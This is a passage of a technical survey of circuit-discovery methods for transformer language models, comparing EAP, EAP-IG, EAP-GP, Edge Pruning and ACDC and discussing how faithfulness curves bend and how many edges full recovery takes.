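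Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. They tested between 2 and 50 steps on IOI, Greater-Than and a gender-bias task. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than, but all higher step counts gave similar results, even though the usual advice for integrated gradients is to take between 20 and 300 steps. They suggest that few steps may be enough because the clean and corrupted prompts are much closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline, and because finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral. An even simpler method, which averages the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts alone, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

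Their measurements support the second explanation. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects on all six tasks, always higher than EAP's. But EAP's ranking of all the edges agreed better with the measured ranking, and EAP-IG generally did better only among the top 50 or so. Most of the 32,491 edges have little effect, so their order hardly matters, and ranking the first few dozen correctly seems to matter more than ranking the rest correctly.

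The straight path between the prompts can also spend much of its length where the loss is flat. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, looked at one IOI edge and found gradients close to zero in the first and last fifth of the path. Of the five points that EAP-IG uses, only those at 0.4 and 0.6 lie well inside the stretch where the gradient responds. Their method chooses a path that depends on the model. Starting from the clean activation, each step moves in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output under corruption, as measured by squared distance:

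$$\gamma_{j+1} \;=\; \gamma_j \;-\; \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j \;=\; \nabla_{\gamma_j}\, \big\| G(\gamma_j) - G(x'_u) \big\|^2$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the current point on the path, $x'_u$ is the corrupted activation and $G$ gives the model's output. The score is the change in the edge's value times the average slope at the points of this path, again with five steps. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives every step the same length, but the rule does not guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted activation. Zhang and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which they attribute to oscillations near the end of the path.

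EAP-GP must compute each point before moving to the next, which takes an extra forward and backward pass for each one. On an A40 GPU, scoring the edges for IOI took 12.6 seconds with EAP, 49.7 with EAP-IG and 232.5 with EAP-GP. Zhang and colleagues report that EAP-GP produces more faithful circuits. All three methods produce a single ranking, so even the slowest has to score the edges only once per curve. EAP-IG remains in common use. For example, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* relied on it in 2026 and tried EAP-GP only in a pilot.

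### Turning scores into a circuit

A list of the highest-scoring edges may not form a working circuit. Suppose a small graph has two routes from the input to the output, one through node A and one through node B, with these scores:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.6 |
| A to output | 0.2 |
| Input to B | 0.3 |
| B to output | 0.5 |

The top two edges, "input to A" and "B to output", don't connect. A receives clean input but can't pass it on, and B can reach the output but receives only corrupted input, so this circuit does exactly as well as an empty one.

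Hanna and colleagues avoid some of these failures by building the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, their greedy algorithm considers only edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with the node it comes from. In the example, it first adds "B to output" (0.5, against 0.2 for "A to output") and then "input to B" (0.3, against 0.2 again), which completes a route from input to output. With a budget of three edges, it would also add "A to output", leaving A without an input. Building backwards rules out nodes without children but allows nodes without parents, and building forwards from the input would do the reverse. Hanna and colleagues think that finding the best connected circuit exactly is probably NP-hard, which would mean that a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist.

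After either procedure, they therefore remove nodes without parents or children, together with their edges, until no such nodes are left. This doesn't change the output when the replacement values are corrupted values, because stranded edges then have no effect. It could change the output when the replacement values are zeros, since a node with an input of zero doesn't necessarily have an output of zero.

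The clean-up changes the number of edges, sometimes drastically. On subject-verb agreement, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the other methods ranked high and which was essential. The EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges lost every edge in the clean-up. The EAP circuit with 1,000 edges kept 807, compared with 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence. Greedy construction did not prevent these losses, because the nodes lacked parents rather than children. The circuit size on the axis can therefore overstate how many edges have any effect.

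Papers differ on how much the choice of procedure matters. Hanna and colleagues used greedy construction because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the top $n$. Mueller and colleagues use the top $n$ by default in MIB, and found that only one of their methods, information flow routes, needed greedy construction to perform well. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* builds circuits greedily and then removes every node with no path back to an embedding. *MINAR* (2026), which studies networks trained to execute algorithms, adds whole paths from input to output, so its circuits are connected from the start. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, combining several methods worked well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), replaces the greedy search with integer programming.

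Edges can be ranked by absolute or signed score, and this choice can produce two quite different curves from the same set of scores. Ranking by absolute score includes edges that strongly hurt performance on the task, while ranking by signed score leaves them out and produces circuits that do the task better. Hanna and colleagues choose absolute scores so that the circuit can include heads like the Negative Name Movers in IOI.

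### Edge Pruning

The gradient methods score each edge in an otherwise intact model, while Edge Pruning adjusts all the edges together, with the cuts it has made so far in place. Bhaskar and colleagues start from the formula for running a circuit, but let each edge's switch, which they call a mask, take any value between 0 and 1. At 0.7, the edge carries 70% of the current output and 30% of the corrupted one. Gradient descent changes only the masks, not the model's weights, to bring the circuit's output close to the full model's in KL divergence.

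This requires changing the model's code. A normal transformer keeps one running sum that every node reads, but here each node receives its own mixture of earlier outputs. The program therefore has to store all the earlier outputs separately, which takes more GPU memory.

At the end of training every mask has to be 0 or 1, and gradient descent would tend to leave many of them somewhere in the middle. Bhaskar and colleagues deal with this by making the masks random during training. Each edge has one learnable number, $\log\alpha$. At every step the program draws $u$ at random between 0 and 1 and computes the mask $z$ from a "hard concrete" distribution:

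$$q = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; 1.2\,q - 0.1)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives a value between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches this range to −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it to between 0 and 1, so a draw can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. For an undecided edge with $\log\alpha = 0$, about 95% of draws fall strictly in between. At $\log\alpha = 3$, about 71% are exactly 1. Training can thus move an edge gradually towards being fully in or fully out, while some draws already remove the edge completely.

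KL divergence alone would favour keeping almost everything, so the training loss has a second part that pushes the sparsity $r$ (the share of edges removed) towards a target $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} \;=\; \lambda_1 (t - r) + \lambda_2 (t - r)^2$$

This is a Lagrangian term. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it. The penalty for missing the target therefore grows as long as the circuit misses it. The target rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps, so edges disappear gradually.

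The method had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone. Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node, which multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges, so training can discard an unimportant node all at once.

The target controls circuit size more directly than ACDC's threshold does, but runs usually settle slightly below the target. To get very sparse circuits, Bhaskar and colleagues set targets as high as 1.1, which is impossible to reach because it would mean removing 110% of the edges. After training, they average all the masks to get the share of edges to keep, then find the cutoff that rounds that share of the masks up to 1. This cutoff is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

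Changing the cutoff changes the number of edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues mention this as a way to get a circuit of an exact size. In principle it could also produce a series of circuits from one training run, but training fits the masks to one level of sparsity, so a cutoff far from the usual one would give a circuit that training did not optimize. For their own curves, they trained again with a new sparsity target for each point.

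A typical run for GPT-2 Small took about 45 minutes on one A100 or H100 GPU, so a ten-point curve takes seven or eight hours. For CodeLlama-13B, each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, which is more than 1,000 GPU-hours per point.

### Nested and unnested series

The top 200 edges of a ranking always include the top 100, so the circuits are nested. Greedy construction also produces nested circuits, because its first 100 steps are the same whatever the final size, and removing stranded edges afterwards preserves the nesting. In a nested series, the difference in faithfulness between the circuits with 100 and 200 edges is the effect of adding those 100 edges. Some of them may also make earlier edges start working. In the example with A and B, the top two edges do nothing, but the third, "input to B", completes a route with one of them, so the circuit gains two working edges at once.

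ACDC's circuits don't have to be nested, because each test depends on what ACDC has already removed. Take two edges that can partly stand in for each other, with these invented effects on the divergence:

| Edges removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First edge only | 0.020 |
| Second edge only | 0.005 |
| Both | 0.500 |

With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC keeps the first edge, because removing it would add 0.020. It then removes the second, which adds only 0.005. With a threshold of 0.05, it removes the first edge and then keeps the second, because removing that too would add 0.480. The higher threshold therefore produces a circuit of the same size that has no edge in common with the other.

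Edge Pruning can produce different circuits even at the same target. Bhaskar and colleagues trained 12 circuits with different random seeds for each of three tasks. Sparsity and KL divergence hardly varied, but the edges did. For most pairs of circuits, 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. If the two circuits are the same size, each contains 67% to 82% of the other's edges. Two neighbouring points on an Edge Pruning curve may therefore differ in many edges for reasons unrelated to the change in size.

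ACDC and Edge Pruning search separately for each circuit, so a smaller circuit need not be a subset of a larger one. This is an advantage if one wants the best circuit at each size, because the best 100 edges may not all be among the best 500, and a nested series can't undo an early choice that later turns out badly. But it makes the slope of the curve harder to interpret, because two neighbouring points may differ simply because one search went worse. ACDC runs sometimes produce a circuit that another run beats on both axes. When Conmy and colleagues compared their results with circuits found by hand, they drew the curve only through the runs that no other run beat and plotted the rest as separate dots. Such a curve shows the best results of a sweep, so it can look smoother than one drawn through every run.

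### Running times and hybrid methods

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on IOI, using one H100 GPU and circuits with about 96.6% of the edges removed.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s |

With 200 examples, ACDC spent a little over half a second on each edge, or more than five hours for one circuit. At the same rates, a ten-point curve would take ACDC about 52 hours and Edge Pruning almost 8. EAP would still take 21 seconds, plus the time to run the ten circuits.

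Edge Pruning's apparent speed advantage over EAP on large datasets, shown in the last column, depends on how the experiment was set up. Bhaskar and colleagues fixed training at 3,000 steps of 32 examples each, so Edge Pruning always processes 96,000 examples. It uses each example 480 times when the dataset has 200 examples, and most examples once when it has 100,000. EAP's running time grows because it processes the entire dataset, although a researcher could run it on a sample instead. Edge Pruning can still use more varied data with almost no increase in running time, whereas every additional example makes all of ACDC's tests slower.

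Several researchers combine a fast method with a slow one. Syed and colleagues ran EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. They recommend this order for future work because it matched a hand-found circuit better than EAP alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses Edge Pruning instead of ACDC for the second step, and also uses the EAP scores to set the starting values of the masks. On IOI, the combination took 1,579 seconds and Edge Pruning alone took 2,921, and the circuits were about equally close to the full model. EAP takes only a few seconds, so nearly all of the combination's time is spent on training, which has to be repeated for each new point on the curve.

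With any such filter, the slow method can't restore an edge that the fast one has discarded. In IOI, the S-Inhibition Heads steer later heads away from the repeated name. They matter mainly in combination with others, so EAP gives them low scores and drops some of them when it produces a small circuit by itself. Gu and colleagues therefore set the EAP cutoff very low, and the heads stayed in the final circuit. They tested only this task and didn't tune the cutoff, so it's unclear how many edges a filter needs to keep in general.

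*MechRL* (2026) also begins with a filtered graph of GPT-2 Small, but shares the computation of the slow stage across many tasks. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges step by step, with faithfulness as the reward. After joint training on twelve behaviours, the same policy found a faithful circuit for each of them and also worked for a behaviour outside its training data.

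## Where the curve bends

Most faithfulness curves rise quickly over the first few hundred edges and then flatten. The circuit size where this happens is the knee, and the part of the curve beyond it is the tail. Stopping at the knee is appealing because the circuit already reproduces most of the behaviour and each further edge adds little. But several reasonable definitions of the knee exist, and they can give sizes that differ by more than a factor of two on the same curve.

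### Three definitions of the knee

Take an invented method whose circuits with $k$ edges have a faithfulness of

$$F(k) \;=\; \frac{k}{k+100}$$

The curve reaches 0.50 at 100 edges, 0.80 at 400, 0.90 at 900 and 0.95 at 1,900. Suppose someone draws it on a square plot that shows sizes up to 2,500 edges.

One definition puts the knee where the line turns most sharply, which means where its curvature is greatest:

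$$\kappa \;=\; \frac{|y''|}{\left(1+y'^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are positions on the plot, as fractions of its width and height, and $y'$ and $y''$ are the first and second derivatives of $y$. This curve bends most sharply at 400 edges, where the line climbs at 45 degrees. On a logarithmic axis from 10 to 2,500 edges, the same numbers form an S, and its upper turn is sharpest at about 810 edges. The knee also moves if the linear axis runs to 10,000 edges instead of 2,500. The early rise then looks steeper, and the sharpest turn is at 900 edges.

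Another definition places the bend at the smallest circuit size that reaches a fixed level of faithfulness. For a level of 85%, this is 567 edges, regardless of how the plot is drawn. But the result depends on the chosen level, since 80% would give 400 edges and 90% would give 900.

One can also put the knee where the marginal gain, the faithfulness that each new edge adds, falls below a cut-off. On this curve the gain per edge is $100/(k+100)^2$, which falls below two percentage points per 100 edges at 607 edges and below one point at 900. Such a cut-off doesn't carry over well to other models. If a larger model had the same curve stretched by a factor of 100, even its first edges would add only one point per 100 edges, so the knee would be at zero under either cut-off.

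| Definition | Knee of the invented curve |
|---|---|
| Greatest curvature, linear axis up to 2,500 edges | 400 |
| Greatest curvature, linear axis up to 10,000 edges | 900 |
| Greatest curvature, logarithmic axis from 10 to 2,500 edges | about 810 |
| First size with a faithfulness of 85% | 567 |
| Gain below one percentage point per 100 edges | 900 |

The point where a measured curve crosses a given level is uncertain because researchers test only some circuit sizes. A curve that first passes 85% at 1,000 edges may have crossed that level anywhere between the previous size tested and 1,000. A curve can also pass a level and then fall back below it. EAP's curve for IOI has a spike of this kind in the tests by Hanna and colleagues, and a spike can make the first crossing misleadingly early. For KL divergence, there is no obvious level to choose, because the divergence of an empty circuit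 differs from task to task.

### ACDC's early plots

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues plotted KL divergence against the number of edges for a much smaller model than GPT-2 Small, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The task was induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, the model should predict "ley". They used 40 passages of web text, each 300 tokens long, and measured the divergence only at the tokens that complete a repeated pair.

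The plots compare ACDC with two older methods, one that learns which nodes to keep and one that ranks nodes by gradients. With zeros as the replacement values, ACDC had a slight advantage above 20 edges, where every circuit that no other circuit beat on both size and faithfulness came from an ACDC run. Part of this advantage probably comes from how Conmy and colleagues measured size. For the other two methods, which select whole nodes, they counted every edge between the nodes that were kept.

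Their results on the Python documentation task give a better idea of where a curve bends. They report three ACDC circuits for this task, and the full model supplies a fourth point:

| Edges | Share of the model | KL divergence | Fall in KL per 100 added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 2.5% | 1.2 | |
| 98 | 7.1% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 258 | 18.7% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 1,377 | 100% | 0 | 0.03 |

The gain per edge falls by a factor of four and then by a factor of seven, so the curve clearly flattens, but four points can't show exactly where. A cut-off of 0.5 per 100 edges would put the knee near 98 edges, and a cut-off of 0.1 would put it near 258. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the 98-edge circuit comes from a run that optimised logit difference. A circuit of the same size from a run that minimised KL divergence might have scored lower, which would make the bend sharper.

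### Six tasks on GPT-2 Small

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues plotted faithfulness against circuit size for six tasks on one model. They compared EAP and EAP-IG with activation patching, which here means ranking edges by the measured effect of cutting each one. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges (about 325 to 650) and at least 85% faithfulness.

| Task | What the curves do |
|---|---|
| IOI | Activation patching quickly passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6 |
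| Gender bias | All methods end above 0.8; the gradient methods lag up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP at small sizes |
| Naming the country of a capital | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP recovers nothing until 1,000 edges; the other methods avoid this failure |
| Naming categories | EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 by 2,000 edges; EAP gets halfway |

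The IOI curves show that a flat stretch can be misleading. GPT-2 Small had a logit difference of 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones, so a faithfulness of 0.6 corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.3. A circuit at that level makes the right name about ten times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 45 times for the full model. Activation patching found small circuits that passed 0.8, so much of what was missing from the EAP-IG circuits depended on a modest number of edges that EAP-IG had ranked too low. The EAP-IG curve alone could be misread as evidence that a small circuit does the main part of the task and the rest depends on thousands of minor edges.

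This gap appeared when the rankings came from logit difference but not when they came from KL divergence. So even for a single method, the loss used for scoring can change where the curve levels off.

On subject-verb agreement, EAP's curve stays near zero up to 1,000 edges, mainly because its circuits lack the edge from the input to the first MLP. A curve like this rises late and has no knee in the usual sense. The position of the rise mostly reflects how low EAP ranked one essential edge, so it is a poor guide to how many edges the task needs.

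The category task is different because every method needed large circuits for it. EAP-IG with KL divergence came closest to full faithfulness, ahead of both rankings based on activation patching. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because the circuit may score well partly by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. Still, the task itself is a more likely cause when methods with different weaknesses all struggle on it than when only one does.

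They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task and without activation patching, which would have taken too long. EAP-IG did better than EAP wherever the methods differed noticeably, and the category circuit was again especially hard to find. The complete failure on subject-verb agreement seemed to disappear. But they didn't test very small circuits on these models, so they could have missed a failure limited to small sizes.

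### KL divergence against sparsity

Bhaskar and colleagues, also in 2024, compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 Small. They plotted KL divergence against sparsity, so larger circuits are on the left and a good curve stays low as long as possible before turning upward. They used four datasets: IOI with a single sentence template, IOI with 30 templates, Greater-Than, and a task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Unlike most earlier studies, they tested circuits on different prompts from the ones used to find them, with more than 36,000 test prompts for the larger IOI dataset.

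On the single-template IOI dataset and the pronoun task, the three methods were fairly close at low sparsity, and Edge Pruning was slightly better at high sparsity. Edge Pruning was clearly ahead on the other two datasets. Its IOI circuit at 98.8% sparsity (roughly 400 of the graph's 32,923 edges) was about as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8% (roughly 1,050 edges). Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the two simpler datasets, with one template or only two likely answers, suit methods that judge each edge separately.

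They also compared the methods at a fixed sparsity of 96.6%, or about 1,100 edges, on a version of IOI with more training data:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | KL, 400 examples | KL, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |

Bhaskar and colleagues use 0.69 as the divergence of a circuit that picks one of the two names at random, and they note that ACDC does worse than this at high sparsity on IOI. The figure is the natural logarithm of 2, which is right for a model that is certain of the name. GPT-2 Small gives a lot of probability to other words, so a circuit that only confused the two names would have a lower divergence. Values of 0.92 and especially 3.47 must therefore also reflect other changes to the output.

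The choice of axis favours Edge Pruning and ACDC over EAP, which has to score edges by another measure. But this can't fully explain the results, because Edge Pruning also found the circuits with the best task scores on all four datasets. On Greater-Than, EAP did better than ACDC at high sparsity and still performed respectably at 99.5%, which leaves about 165 edges.

The sparsest circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues drew as diagrams are past the bend, where faithfulness is lower. A pronoun circuit with about 70 edges had a KL divergence of 0.49 and chose the right pronoun only 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A Greater-Than circuit with about 75 edges had a divergence of 0.40 but still favoured valid years, with a probability difference of 0.44. They chose these circuits because more faithful ones had too many edges to fit in a readable figure.

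### Picking one circuit from the curve

To study a circuit, a researcher has to pick one point on the curve, and most of the papers here do this by fixing a level of faithfulness. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits across tasks, they took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) set the level at 80% in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They needed circuits for many training checkpoints of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so drawing a full curve for each would have taken a lot of compute.

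Instead, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and ran a binary search over sizes from one edge to 5% of the model. The search tests a circuit from the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if the circuit passes or the upper half if it fails, until one size is left. In a graph like GPT-2 Small's, 5% is about 1,625 edges, so 11 tests are enough.

This shortcut assumes that once a curve passes 80%, it stays above 80%. Suppose a curve first passes 80% at 300 edges, dips to 78% between 700 and 900, and then recovers. The search starts at about 813 edges, where faithfulness is below 80%, so it tests only larger circuits from then on. It returns a circuit of about 900 edges, three times as large as necessary. The search also has no valid answer if the curve stays below 80% throughout the range, as the EAP-IG curve for IOI did in the earlier experiment on GPT-2 Small.

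Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, describe the same kind of search on Mamba, a recurrent network without attention heads. Each of its 48 layers still adds its output to a residual stream, so they could draw edges between layers, rank them and search for the smallest set that reached a chosen score.

A circuit's size can be a poor guide to its mechanism. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit sizes sometimes fluctuated a lot during training, with no clear pattern, although their tests on IOI suggested that the models kept using the same algorithm. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. But this comparison counts nodes, and larger models have more nodes in total, so it doesn't show that their circuits use a larger share of them.

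Small changes in the faithfulness level can also cause large changes in circuit size. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measures how well circuits reproduce a language model's tendency to refuse a request. It compares a direct search from input to output with a two-stage search. The two-stage search finds one circuit before layer 15 and another after it, then joins them through the activations at that layer.

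| Edges | Faithfulness, two-stage search | Faithfulness, direct search |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.49% | 54.85% |
| 8,199 | 84.45% | 73.63% |
| 8,699 | 84.87% | 74.39% |
| 10,699 | 85.61% | 71.10% |

With a faithfulness threshold of 84%, the choice is the two-stage circuit with 8,199 edges. At 85%, the circuit with 8,699 edges falls just short, and the next one in the table has 2,000 more. The two-stage curve flattens, gaining about 0.25 percentage points per 100 edges up to 8,199 edges but only 0.04 per 100 over the last 2,000. The table has no sizes between its first two rows, so the bend could be anywhere between them.

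The faithfulness level can also determine which of two models looks simpler. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares a conventionally trained GPT-2 Small with one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input embeddings. On IOI, the conventional model reaches 70% faithfulness at 512 edges and the robust one at 1,000. Both reach 85% at 1,000, and at higher levels the robust model needs fewer edges. The paper counts a subgraph as a circuit only if it has at least 85% faithfulness and calls the smaller ones partial subgraphs, so by its own standard the 70% results can't be used to compare circuit sizes.

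Some researchers fix the size instead and report the resulting faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives its main results for circuits with 5% of the edges and includes curves over other sizes in an appendix. At 5%, EAP circuits for GPT-2 scored between −0.85 and 0.40 on the versions of IOI they were discovered on. A fixed size makes circuits easy to compare, but it may be far past the knee for one method and well before it for another.

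### Task, model or method

In the six-task study, only the task varied, and the position of the knee differed widely. Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG circuits of 300 edges for Greater-Than with prices, 200 for Greater-Than with number sequences, and 300 for naming a country's capital. The category task needed a much larger circuit on the same model. Harder tasks on larger models can require far more edges. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports a normalised faithfulness of about 0.6 on multiple-choice exam questions, using 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. This is only 1.3% of the graph, but 15 to 25 times as many edges as in those GPT-2 circuits, for lower faithfulness.

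In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The models had to continue sentences with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" makes an inanimate cause more likely. They tested fixed sizes from 30 to 300 edges, then 20 larger sizes at even ratios, and took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other three models, even though Llama and Gemma are about as large as Qwen.

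Each model's circuit was the same size across three different samples of prompts, and random circuits of equal size recovered almost nothing. But the prompts differed between models, because Punzo and colleagues searched for each model's circuit on sentences that the model handled correctly and by a clear margin. Some of the difference in size could therefore come from the sentences. Qwen's small circuit may also be more specialised. On sentences from another dataset with the same possible answers, its accuracy was only 33%, compared with 70% to 95% for the other three circuits.

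Punzo and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked edges from the otherwise intact models. Removing 20 pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four. So the models can't do without a very small number of edges, but rebuilding 85% of the behaviour takes a large part of the graph. For the same ranking, a plot of damage against edges removed would therefore bend much earlier than the usual curve.

Changing only a model's training seems to move the knee less, at least on IOI. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* includes nine versions of GPT-2 Small, with different amounts of adversarial training and two text collections. Eight first reached 85% at 1,000 edges, and the ninth at 2,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all nine models started from the same checkpoint and the tested circuit sizes roughly double each time, so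 the true crossing for those eight is somewhere between 512 and 1,000 edges.

The study used EAP-IG, the method whose IOI curve levelled off near 0.6 in a 2024 study. Its corrupted prompts swap the two names, whereas those in the earlier study introduced a third name. This changes both the edge scores and the zero point of the faithfulness scale, so 85% in one study isn't directly comparable to 85% in the other.

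The number of edges needed depends on the search method, even when the model, task and corrupted prompts stay the same. In the refusal experiment, the direct search needed 21,605 edges for a connected circuit with 86.5% faithfulness, about twice as many as the two-stage search needed for 85.6%. The edge counts may make the two-stage search look somewhat better than it is, because it passes on the complete activations at layer 15, which combine the outputs of many earlier nodes. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Edge Pruning needed less than 40% as many edges as ACDC for about the same KL divergence.

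Tasks and models influence where a curve bends, but one method's curve isn't enough to separate their influence from the method's mistakes. If someone finds a 400-edge circuit with 85% faithfulness, 400 edges are enough to reach 85% under that test, whatever method found them. But if a curve flattens at 60%, the missing behaviour may need thousands of edges, or just a few that the method ranked too low. The bend in one method's curve is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of edges needed for the faithfulness reached there, and a better method could lower it.

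## How many edges full recovery takes

Beyond the knee of the curve, a small gain in faithfulness can take more edges than all the earlier gains combined. In one version of GPT-2 Small, 1,000 edges recover 87% of the IOI behaviour, but 8,000 recover only 91%. Another version, trained from the same starting point, reaches 97% with 2,000. Both results come from Adam Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. The edges in a long tail like the first one could be edges the model uses, or edges a better search would have left out.

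### The tail in two versions of GPT-2 Small

Elimadi investigated whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits. The two main models are copies of the public GPT-2 Small checkpoint, further trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The standard copy got ordinary next-word training. For the robust copy, half of the loss came from text under attack. The attack took ten small steps to shift the token embeddings by up to 10% of their average length, in whatever direction worsened the predictions most. After training, such an attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

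Both models still chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts. The robust model also looked simpler internally. In a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations, 1,196 features were active at the relevant positions of the prompts, compared with 1,612 for the standard model.

To compare circuits, Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts and tested 16 circuit sizes. The larger ones gave these results:

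| Edges | Share of the model | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard model first reaches 85% at 1,000 edges, 90% at 4,000 and 95% at 16,000. The robust model first reaches these levels at 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 edges. The two circuits therefore look equally large at 85%, but the standard model's looks eight times as large at 95%.

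The factor of eight is rough because each of these sizes is about double the one before, so the true ratio could be anything from 4 to 16. The 90% result is also sensitive to small errors. The standard curve is so flat there that raising it by 0.01 would move the crossing to 2,000 edges, and lowering it by 0.02 would move it to 16,000. Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model, on one set of prompts, and gives no error bars for it.

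The robust model's faithfulness also drops from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000. It stays above 95% at all tested sizes from 8,000 edges up, while the standard model's does so from 16,000 up. By this measure, the gap is a factor of two.

The difference was in the same direction in other models. Elimadi trained five more copies with weaker attacks or less weight on the attacks, and another pair on FineWeb, a different collection of web text.

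| Model | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Five other adversarially trained models | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard, FineWeb | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust, FineWeb | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Two of the five extra models failed a check on whether they resist strong attacks as well as weak ones, but their circuits fit the pattern too. The comparison group is the weak point, because it has only one standard model per text collection, and Elimadi didn't measure how much the tail would vary if the standard training were repeated with another random seed. On Greater-Than, the standard model needed 8,000 edges to reach 95% and the robust one needed 2,000, but the robust model is worse at the task, with a probability difference of 0.44 instead of 0.67, so its circuit has less to reproduce.

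Elimadi also reports the area under each IOI curve, which is larger for the standard model (0.87) than for the robust one (0.60). The horizontal axis is the natural logarithm of the edge count, so a perfect curve would have an area of about 10.4, not 1. Circuits of up to 512 edges take up 60% of that axis and account for the standard model's whole advantage. On a linear axis they take up 1.6%, and the same faithfulness values give areas of 0.944 for the standard model and 0.964 for the robust one. Elimadi uses the area to describe partial recovery and not to compare circuit sizes, which seems right.

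### What counts as full recovery

A faithfulness of 1 means only that the circuit's average score equals the model's. The circuit can score higher than the model on some prompts and lower on others, as long as the differences cancel. A KL divergence of 0 is much stricter, because every probability has to match on every prompt. Accuracy is the share of prompts the circuit answers correctly, and exact match is the share on which it gives the model's answer, right or wrong.

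The choice of measure can greatly change the size of the circuit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has 34 hidden neurons. They removed neurons one by one by setting their values to zero, as long as the remaining neurons still met a condition on sample images.

| Condition | Average circuit size |
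|---|---|
| The winning digit keeps at least half of its lead over the runner-up | 5.2 neurons |
| The logit difference changes by at most 2 | 12.6 neurons |
| No logit changes by more than 4 | 25.6 neurons |

Even when the measure stays the same, a stricter tolerance requires more neurons. Circuits whose logit difference could change by up to 3 had 9.4 neurons on average, and those whose logit difference could change by up to 0.5 had 19.7. So this network has a tail too, although it has fewer neurons than GPT-2 Small has attention heads.

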